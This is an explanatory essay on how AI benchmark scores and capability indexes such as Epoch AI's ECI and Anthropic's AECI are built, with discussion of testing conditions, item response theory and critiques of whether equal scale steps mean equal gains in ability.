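The same model can earn very different scores depending on how testers run it. The number of attempts is the simplest example. Suppose a tester collects n answers to a problem, of which c are correct. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the usual estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

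C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 3 of 10 answers are correct, the model scores 30% for one attempt and 92% for five. Making a model's answers more random can also lower its score for one attempt but raise it for a hundred, because varied attempts are less likely to repeat the same mistake.

Scores also depend on how much computing a system uses. ARC Prize reported that the o3 preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in one run and 88% in another that used 172 times as much computing. That is an average gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling of computing. A trend line would show a jump from the previous month's best contest entry of about 20 points using the lower score, or about 32 using the higher one.

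A chart of the best score at any price reflects both better models and higher spending. Suppose that ability at a fixed cost of $1 per task rises by one unit a year on the logistic curve, that each tenfold increase in spending adds half a unit, and that testers spend ten times as much every year. The ability implied by the best scores then rises by 1.5 units a year, and half a unit of that comes from higher spending.

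| Year | Score at $1 per task | Highest spending per task | Best score at any price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | $1 | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | $10 | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | $100 | 73% |
| 4 | 73% | $1,000 | 92% |

In this example, ability rises 1.5 units a year regardless of cost, compared with 1 unit a year at fixed cost. If testers then stopped raising their budgets, the line would rise more slowly even though the models were improving as fast as before. The opposite happened when reasoning models arrived. They gave developers a new way to turn spending into higher scores, which may explain part of the speed-up in best scores.

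The best score at any price shows what someone with a large budget can already do, which matters for judging dangers. The score at a fixed cost is a better guide to what will be worth using widely. But a fixed number of dollars does not buy a fixed amount of computing. Cognition defines cost as the average spending per run at list prices, including public discounts, so a price cut would make a model look more efficient on its chart even if the model had not changed.

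The surrounding software can affect a score more than the spending does, as GPT-6 Astra's two runs on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) therefore ranks combinations of model and software. Claude Fable 5.1 with the programming tool Claude Code came first, succeeding in 38.8% of attempts at ten tasks from private company code. Ranking combinations describes the result more accurately, but a trend in these scores still doesn't distinguish progress in models from progress in tools.

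### Developers' scores and independent ones

Developers choose the test conditions for the scores they publish, and they often disclose little about those conditions. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. The published scores placed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at programming, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie does not believe this ranking, because companies say so little about their prompts, tools and sampling that two scores may not be comparable.

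Independent tests can give much lower scores than developers report. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the version released in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version under different conditions, so both scores may be correct. But a chart that used OpenAI's score for o3 and Epoch AI's score for the next model would understate the progress between the two models.

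Outside testers can also make a capable model look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same prompt for every model on GSM8K, say their scores may be lower than the developers' because they did not search for each model's best prompt. By default, their testing software cut answers off after 256 tokens (word fragments). They raised the limit to 1,000 after noticing that some models could not finish their reasoning. Under the default limit, models that reason at greater length would have lost points, and a trend based on those scores would have understated their improvement.

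Developers also decide which benchmarks to report. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to use it less for later models or drop it. At least one company's models had scored above 80% on 27 of the 52 benchmarks, and 60% of the other 25 were introduced in 2025. A series of scores taken from developers' announcements therefore tends to end just as the scores get high, and the next model's results are often on different benchmarks.

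Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include the results of checks for faulty questions and leaks, any requirements that the hidden tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. The second score could be especially useful for measuring a trend. If the full score rises from one model to the next while the score on the cleaner questions stays level, the improvement probably comes from leaks or faulty questions.

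## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks distinguish between the leading models for only a year or two, so measuring a long trend means combining results from many benchmarks, and hardly any model has been tested on all of them. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. A pupil who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, and the marks alone don't show which exam was harder.

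### Ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Testing specialists developed it for schools. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer follows the logistic curve:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − d))

Here σ is the curve, θ is the pupil's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

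Examiners don't know the pupils' abilities or the exams' difficulties in advance, but they can work out both if some pupils sit both exams. Suppose 100 pupils do so and average 80% on one and 50% on the other. The pupils are the same, so the gap must come from the exams. Once examiners know how much harder one exam is, they can compare two pupils who each sat only one of them. Examiners can also link the exams through questions that appear in both, known as anchor items.

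The ECI applies this idea to AI models. An exam board has every pupil's answer to every question, whereas Epoch AI often has only a model's overall score on a benchmark. It therefore treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question that can earn part marks:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its discrimination.

Two equally difficult benchmarks can behave very differently. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, as does WeirdML, which tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems.

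| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML therefore stays useful for longer but measures ECI less precisely. Near the middle of the curve, an error of four percentage points in a model's score shifts the implied ECI by about 2 points on WeirdML and 0.8 on ARC-AGI.

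### Three models and two benchmarks

Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two on a common scale. In a simple example, both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1, and only model B was tested on both.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

On the logistic curve, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. If the old benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, A is therefore at −1 and B is at 2. B scores 27% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B, at 3. C scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts C one unit above its difficulty, at 4. A and C are therefore five units apart, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts the scores missing from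 the table. A should score about 2% on the new benchmark, and C about 98% on the old one.

The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. Suppose B had been trained on some of the old benchmark's questions and would otherwise have scored 73%. At 73%, B would be at 1, the new benchmark at 2 and C at 3, which cuts the distance between A and C from five units to four. B's inflated score would therefore overstate C's progress, even though C was never tested on the old benchmark.

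Such errors partly cancel out when more models link the benchmarks, unless the errors are all in the same direction. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, from autumn 2025, no model had a score on both FrontierMath and GSM8K, a school arithmetic test. A third mathematics benchmark, OTIS Mock AIME, linked the two with a set of competition-style problems.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
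|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | |
| Kimi K2 | | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | | 87% | 25% |

About 40 model versions had scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, but only five had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. Those five scored 82% to 92% on GSM8K and 1% to 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores are close to the flat ends of both curves, where a small error in the score causes a large error in estimated capability, so the direct link between GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME is weak. The dozens of other benchmarks in the index supply further links.

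### Fixing the zero and the unit

Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks on the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does multiplying the capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing the discriminations by 10. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, or each new calculation could come out on a different scale.

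*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It anchors the scale to WinoGrande, a pronoun test, by giving that benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65.

The ECI instead sets its scale with two models, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Giving those scores to models B and C in the example makes each original unit 10 points, puts A at 100 and lowers both discriminations to 0.1. Epoch AI may later choose new reference points, which would change the scores but not which of two gains is larger.

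### Fitting the index

The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards, benchmark creators and model developers. Epoch AI reports using 41 benchmarks. It looks for varied, economically valuable and widely used benchmarks that are not yet saturated, and it has added old, easy ones to extend the scale downwards. It leaves out leaderboards that rank models by people's votes between pairs of answers, because these don't give a score between 0 and 1.

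A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. All its scores then count, including those outside that range. The calculation does not use release dates, developers or computing power, so it does not assume a rising trend.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and real scores. Their software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, then adjusts them all together. A mild penalty on large values keeps the estimates from drifting to extremes where data are scarce. The calculation takes a few seconds.

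In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* explains that this gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models. The software first treats a very wide range of capabilities and difficulties as equally likely. It then draws thousands of complete sets of values, drawing those that match the scores well more often than those that match badly.

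A model's ECI is its average over these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The chance that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which it scores higher. Calculated this way, Epoch AI's estimates give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no margin of error because their scores are fixed at 130 and 150 in every draw. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

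The software also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If σ_b is the typical error at an expected score of 50%, the typical error at any expected score s is

2 × σ_b × √(s × (1 − s))

A benchmark whose error is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% has an error of 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%. Noisy benchmarks influence the result less than consistent ones.

The noise model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI records them as 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on this choice. With a discrimination of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above, and 99.99% puts it 9.2 units above. A model that answered every question correctly could belong at any of these levels. The leading models have the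 most perfect scores, so this choice probably affects them most.

The change of method itself made little difference. Models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average.

### What the first study found

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In one of several checks, the ranking agreed with users' impressions, for example by placing GPT-5 above o3. In another, predicted scores accounted for 71% of the variation in real scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. This second check was fairly easy to pass because the formula had been fitted to the same scores.

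A harder check used METR's time horizons, which are not among the index's 38 benchmarks. The researchers fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but with only about ten models.

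Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A single number therefore describes Claude and Gemini models less well than it describes an average model.

The best capability score rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Extending this trend gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, roughly three such steps above GPT-5. Ho and colleagues called this forecast naive and showed that one made the same way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because reasoning models were about to appear.

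The new forecast has also been too low so far. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, an ECI of 174, the highest yet and 24 points above GPT-5. That is a gain of about one unit on the paper's scale in 15 months, while the forecast was about 0.7. The conversion is rough because the benchmarks and the method have both changed since the paper.

GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, at 169. Its first published score, in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, was 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever new scores arrive, so a model's ECI can change even if its own results stay the same. The three-point revision is small compared with the gain from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2, but it matters much more for the last step of the trend. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 5 points,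 and the lead would be 8 points with Astra's original score.

### How much less computing the same capability needs

Ho and colleagues also used the index to estimate how quickly developers are learning to get more from the same amount of computing. They assumed that capability depends on training computation F, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

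Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b represents the quality of the training method. Estimating k requires models that differ in computation but not in method. The researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by the same method. On average k was 0.168, so doubling the computation added about 0.12 units of capability.

With k known, they calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year. They left out distilled models, which learn by imitating larger ones and so benefit from computation that F does not include. With an unchanged method, computation would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, to produce the same gain, so the training computation needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth each year.

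This ratio depends heavily on k, but not on the unit of the scale, because doubling every capability would double both numbers in the exponent.

| Llama generation used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The plausible saving therefore ranges from none to fiftyfold. The high figure comes from Llama 3.1's low value of k, because if extra computation helps less, better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues distrust that value but found no good reason to exclude it. Including distilled models lowers the central estimate to about fivefold.

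Factors other than better training methods can also raise b. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which uses extra computation while answering, but F counts only training computation. Practice on test-like questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found so important, raises b too. The sixfold figure is best read as the drop in training computation needed to reach a given benchmark-based capability score, with a wide margin of error.

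### Averages that start again

A simpler index averages several benchmark scores. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led it with 61 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The top score had been 69 in August 2025. It fell because Artificial Analysis replaced easy tests with harder ones, not because models became worse.

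A model that scores 90% and 70% on two tests averages 80%. If the publisher replaces the first test with one on which the model scores 20%, the average falls to 45%. The ECI formula would give the new test a high difficulty and leave the model's score roughly unchanged, provided enough models had taken both the new test and some older ones.

After even a small revision to the index, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless someone runs the older models on the new set of tests, and developers eventually withdraw old models. The index combined ten tests when Fable 5 came out in June, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, and nine when Opus 5 followed in July.

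Within one version, an average has advantages over the ECI because anyone can check the calculation and the models all take the same tests under one organisation's conditions. But even a complete set of scores can include results that partly measure a different model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the model's safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

### Anthropic's version

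Anthropic calculates its own index, the AECI, by the same method. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the evaluations Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes a data set of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A limited number of shared results connect this data set to Epoch AI's. METR used the AECI for the main chart of its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

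oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the AECI values that Kaplan published for several models. Comparing them with the ECI values in Epoch AI's 2025 data shows how closely the two indexes agree.

| Model | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128–129 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134 | 133 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136–139 | 140 |
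| o1 | 141 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 144 | 149 |

The ranges cover different versions or reasoning settings. The two indexes presumably match at 130 by design. Most of their other values are within about two points of each other, which is reassuring because the indexes are built largely from different tests, though the results they share account for some of the agreement. But o3 scores five points higher on Anthropic's AECI. The increase from GPT-4.5 to o3 is 12 points on the AECI and about 8 on Epoch AI's index, so the gain from reasoning models would look about 50% larger on the AECI.

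Private benchmarks are less likely to leak into training data, and a company can run them on every model it builds, including unreleased ones, but outsiders cannot see what the tests contain or check the scores. Anthropic's staff also choose the benchmarks and the training goals. If they train models for the abilities they test, the AECI could rise faster than general capability without anyone intending it.

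### Weak points and Epoch AI's replies

Both indexes depend on the quality of the table of scores behind them. In Ho and colleagues' data, 81% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had no score. These gaps are not random, because older models are rarely run on new tests and developers may publish only favorable results. Epoch AI accepts that relying on developers' reports alone could bias the index, but says that its own tests and those of independent leaderboards reduce this effect because they are published whatever the outcome. They don't remove the problem, because outside scores come from different prompts and software. Where Ho and colleagues had several results for the same model under different settings, they used the highest.

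Treating each benchmark as one item also gives some odd weights. MMLU has about 16,000 questions and FrontierMath's Tier 4 has a few dozen, but each supplies one score per model. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any model's answers. Similarly, a skill gets extra weight when several benchmarks test nearly the same thing. Using answers to individual questions would help, but many benchmarks have only published totals, and the researchers preferred to cover a wider range of tasks.

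The top of the scale is the least certain part, because few benchmarks are still hard for the best models. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of the ECI, in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 would place an AI model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. Adding questions of the same difficulty would not reduce the uncertainty much, since an AI model that has mastered the existing questions would answer the new ones too.

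Almost every model scores near zero on new, very hard benchmarks, so the scores barely show how difficult those benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty. A model that suddenly does well on such a benchmark may then be rated too highly until enough strong models have taken it to correct the difficulty estimate.

The choice of benchmarks can decide which model leads. To show this, Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general one. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. A general index with more programming tests and fewer mathematics tests could have put Fable 5.1 ahead. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The code is public,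 and they suggest that anyone who disagrees with the selection refit the index with other benchmarks or weights.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI overestimates models whose developers train towards the tests, and it has no remedy for this. It sees some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models train towards the tests more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leading private ones than their ECI scores suggest.

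## Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability

If Epoch AI had a complete table of reliable scores and everyone agreed on which benchmarks to include, the ECI would rank models well, but a 10-point gain near the top of the scale might still represent a different amount of ability from one near the bottom. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this equality comes from the formula, not the scores.

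### How the formula sets the spacing

The argument has four steps:

1. Scores put models in order. A model that beats another on nearly every benchmark is very probably the more capable one.
2. Scores do not fix the distances between models. Those come from the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. The ECI uses the logistic curve.
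3. A different curve fits the same scores equally well, provided someone renumbers the abilities to match.
4. A chart of ability over time may therefore look straight, or look as if it is accelerating, partly because of the curve its makers chose.

Simple arithmetic proves the third step. With a discrimination of 1, the logistic formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Now define a model's strength as e^ability and a benchmark's resistance as e^difficulty. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^ability gives

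score = strength / (strength + resistance)

The two formulas are the same equation in different symbols. The table shows the best model over four years on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2, or a resistance of 7.4.

| Year | Ability | Strength | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |

Ability rises linearly, by one unit a year, while strength rises exponentially, by 1.7, then 4.7, then 12.7. Both scales predict the same score on every benchmark, so further testing could not show which one is the true measure of progress.

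Milder renumberings also change the shape of a trend. In six sets of test data, Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found that harder questions tended to have higher discrimination. Lord called this "unpleasant" and removed it by renumbering the ability scale. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, reproduces one version, which replaces ability θ with a quantity proportional to

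−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

Abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become about −0.3, 1.2, 3.2 and 6.0. The yearly gains are then 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8, so progress that was steady on the original scale doubles in speed on the new one. Lord saw no firm reason to prefer either scale. Lewis reports a similar pattern in the ECI, where harder benchmarks tend to discriminate more sharply. Lord's remedy would stretch the top of the ECI and make recent progress look faster.

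The choice of scale affects how the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 compares with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues extended their data back before 2023 and put a version of GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second jump is over 60% larger than the first, although many people had found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that the early data are too sparse to trust. Lewis argues that the formula produced the spacing, so there was no reason to expect it to match people's impressions. Taking the logarithm of all three numbers makes the jumps nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.48, and with a matching change to the curve the predicted scores stay the same.

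### When the data can choose a curve

Renumbering the scale leaves every prediction unchanged, but switching to a different curve without renumbering changes the predictions, so evidence can sometimes favour one curve over another. Chess ratings once used a curve based on the normal distribution, which was replaced by the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted.

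The evidence from benchmark scores is less decisive. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a clipped straight line, on which the score rises evenly with ability until it reaches 100% and then stays there. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%. Two other standard criteria favoured the logistic curve, but Ho and colleagues concluded that both performed similarly well. The curves still differ in how much ability a given rise in score takes. Rising from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in ability as rising from 88% to 95% on the logistic curve, but more than three times as much on the straight line.

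With a single benchmark, any rising curve relating ability to score works, because the choice of curve defines the scale. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks must assume that they all follow the same curve, shifted and stretched to fit each one. The scores can be used to test this assumption, and if it holds, the spacing of the scale has some basis in the data. Lewis doubts that it holds. It would mean that on every benchmark, rising from 27% to 50% takes the same gain in ability as rising from 73% to 88%. A benchmark with half easy questions and half very hard ones would violate the assumption, since models would stay near 50% for a long time before solving any of the hard ones.

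### A unit from matching scores

The Rasch model, a version of item response theory, gives every question the same discrimination, so each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. The table shows three AI models and two benchmarks that fit the Rasch model.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 27% |
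| B | 73% | 50% |
| C | 88% | 73% |

Model B does as well on the harder benchmark as model A does on the easier one. Model C does as well on the harder benchmark as B does on the easier one. The steps from A to B and from B to C therefore each make up for the same increase in difficulty, and in that sense they are equal. This conclusion depends only on matching scores, not on the logistic curve.

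Ballou uses this reasoning, known as conjoint measurement, to show that the renumbering argument proves less than many psychometricians think. A renumbering that made the step from B to C larger than the step from A to B would keep the ranking but lose the information that both steps offset the same change in difficulty. If the pattern holds for every pair of benchmarks, the scores support more than a ranking.

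The meaning of "equal" is still open, because equal steps on this scale are equal multiples on the strength scale. Ballou describes a factory with the same ambiguity. Thirty workers rotate among thirty machines, and the firm knows only the daily output of each pairing. A measurement theorist uses those figures to build a scale of worker productivity with equal steps. An engineer with a stopwatch then finds that output is proportional to the share of the day the worker spends working, multiplied by the share of the day the machine runs. The theorist's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's.

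If three workers work 25%, 50% and 100% of the time, the theorist finds two equal gaps, because each is a doubling, while the engineer finds the second gap twice as large as the first. Both scales are sound. A firm that pays for output would want the engineer's scale, but it could not learn that from the output table alone. Ability and strength are related in the same way as these two scales, and choosing between them also requires information from outside the benchmarks.

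Real tests rarely meet the conditions. Benchmarks differ in discrimination, as WeirdML and ARC-AGI do on the ECI, so one may be harder for weak models and the other for strong models. Some supporters of the Rasch model conclude that only tests with equal discrimination can have equal units. Ballou thinks this goes too far, because mathematicians have extended the proof to tests whose discrimination varies. But the conditions are strict, and there is usually too little data on each test-taker to reveal violations. Test makers also discard questions that do not fit their model, which makes a good fit weaker evidence for the model. Checking the conditions would be even harder for the ECI, because most of its table is empty.

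Lewis's main objection to the Rasch scale is that even a perfect one measures success on its questions. On a Rasch scale, raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability for a very hard question as for a very easy one. Ballou points out that this is hard to reconcile with other ideas of achievement, such as how long each question takes to learn or how hard a teacher must work.

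### Order alone, or the odds of winning

Mokken scaling avoids the problem by dropping the assumption about the curve's shape. It requires only that a more able test-taker never has a lower chance of success on any question. This is a much safer assumption, but it produces only a ranking. The ranking can support the claim that Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-5, but not that the gap between them is larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4.

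Elo ratings, which chess players use, keep the distances but give them a narrower meaning. If A and B are two players' ratings, the first player's expected result is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected result of 64%, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Behind the ratings is a strength like the one in the first table. It has a true zero, at which a player always loses, and in a game without draws, doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. The same calculation works for a benchmark. A model that scores 50% has even odds of a correct answer, twice the odds of a model that scores 33%.

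In a game, the odds of winning are close to what people mean by skill. Elsewhere, they also depend on how small a difference in ability the contest can detect. Lewis imagines Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob, applying for the same jobs as him. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's "job Elo" is far above Bob's with the first employer and almost equal to his with the second, although neither person's productivity has changed. Likewise, a model that wins 99.9% of programming contests against another has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but this does not show that it is 1,000 times better at programming.

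### Michell's challenge to psychometrics

The psychologist Joel Michell raised a more basic doubt about whether abilities have amounts at all. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) argues that psychometricians assume psychological attributes are quantitative and hardly recognise that this is a hypothesis. Length is quantitative because the difference between any two lengths is itself a length. Levels of an ability might have an order even if the differences between them are not amounts of that ability.

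Learning to read shows why gains in ability may be hard to compare in size. Ballou quotes the testing specialist Wendy Yen, who observed that a child learns the names of letters one day, their sounds another and the meaning of groups of letters a third. Each step is progress, but it isn't obvious what would make one twice as large as another. AI progress raises the same difficulty, since working out what a pronoun refers to and proving a new theorem may differ in kind as well as in degree.

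In a reply to critics, Michell argued that this criticism also applies to item response theory, because its claim to measure rests entirely on its weakest part, the assumed distribution of errors. If each of ten questions had a precise ability threshold, with every model above it passing and every model below it failing, the results would rank the models perfectly but would not show how far apart they were. The usual scale gets its distances from models near a threshold sometimes passing and sometimes failing, so a more precise test would destroy the information that sets the unit. Lewis suggests a partial answer, that a 70% chance of success is more informative about a model than a pass alone. But this works only if the variation reflects ability and not noise in the test.

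Supporters of the Rasch model reply that fitting it to data tests the hypothesis instead of assuming it. *Scientific Measurement*, an article on a website devoted to the method, argues that the model specifies how people and questions must interact for a valid scale to exist, so data can refute it. This reply is fair when researchers run the test and accept a failure, but it doesn't cover indexes like the ECI, whose makers fit the formula for convenience. A poor fit also doesn't show which assumption was wrong, since bad questions can cause a poor fit even if the ability is quantitative.

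### What happened when schools joined their tests

Education researchers have spent a century trying to join the tests for successive school years into one scale, a task much like Epoch AI's. They call it vertical scaling. The table shows arithmetic results from the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, an American test series to which its publisher first applied item response theory in 1981. The first two columns come from Yen's figures, which Ballou reprints. The last column divides each gain by the standard deviation, or spread, of the pupils' scores in the earlier grade.

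| Grades | Average gain in points | Gain relative to the spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 186 | 1.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 67 | 0.9 |
| 3 to 4 | 33 | 0.8 |
| 4 to 5 | 23 | 0.7 |
| 5 to 6 | 14 | 0.6 |
| 11 to 12 | 0 | 0 |

Pupils appear to learn 13 times as much between the first and second grades as between the fifth and sixth when gains are measured in points, but only twice as much when gains are measured relative to the spread of scores.

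Some of the slowdown may be real, because older pupils spend less time on basic arithmetic. Ballou suspects the scale exaggerates it. If harder questions require larger gains in knowledge than easier ones do, a scale that treats those gains as equal will make the upper grades look closer together than they are.

*The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009) compares eight scales built by different methods from the same answers to reading tests, which pupils across Colorado took from 2003 to 2006. The methods differed in their version of item response theory, how they linked the grades and how they estimated ability. These choices changed how much growth the scales showed, but growth slowed with age on all eight. This is stronger evidence that growth slows than of how much it slows, and the scales could share a distortion because they all came from the same family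 of models.

An older method, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1925, relies on assumptions about how ability is distributed among pupils. *A comparison of developmental scales based on Thurstone methods* (1998) applied three versions of it to mathematics tests in North Carolina, along with two analyses based on item response theory. In all five, average performance rose from grade 3 to grade 8. Only one of the Thurstone versions gave results similar to those from item response theory.

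Lewis describes the wider record as worse than these two studies suggest. Learning appears to level off or accelerate depending on the method, and there is little evidence to settle which is right. The Center for Assessment's *Student Growth Measures for Accountability* also describes the equal-interval property of such scales as open to debate. The ECI lacks the stable curriculum and the thousands of pupils per question that school testing has.

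### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the scale can be a convention, as long as everyone keeps to it. The ECI's formula defines what a point means, even if "ability" has no definite meaning. On WeirdML, a gain of 6 ECI points multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 1.6, and a gain of 14 points multiplies it by about 3.1. Leading scores were found to rise by 6 points a year for conventional models and 14 for reasoning models. On this reading, that finding describes how fast those ratios grow, and further testing could confirm or refute it. The reply works, but it supports a narrower claim than most people take from the chart.

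A second reply is that changing the curve makes little difference overall. Lewis accepts much of this, and finds that replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the originals. But the pace of progress can change a lot even when the correlation is that high. The numbers from 1 to 10 also have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, yet the last step between the squares, from 81 to 100, is more than six times the first, from 1 to 4.

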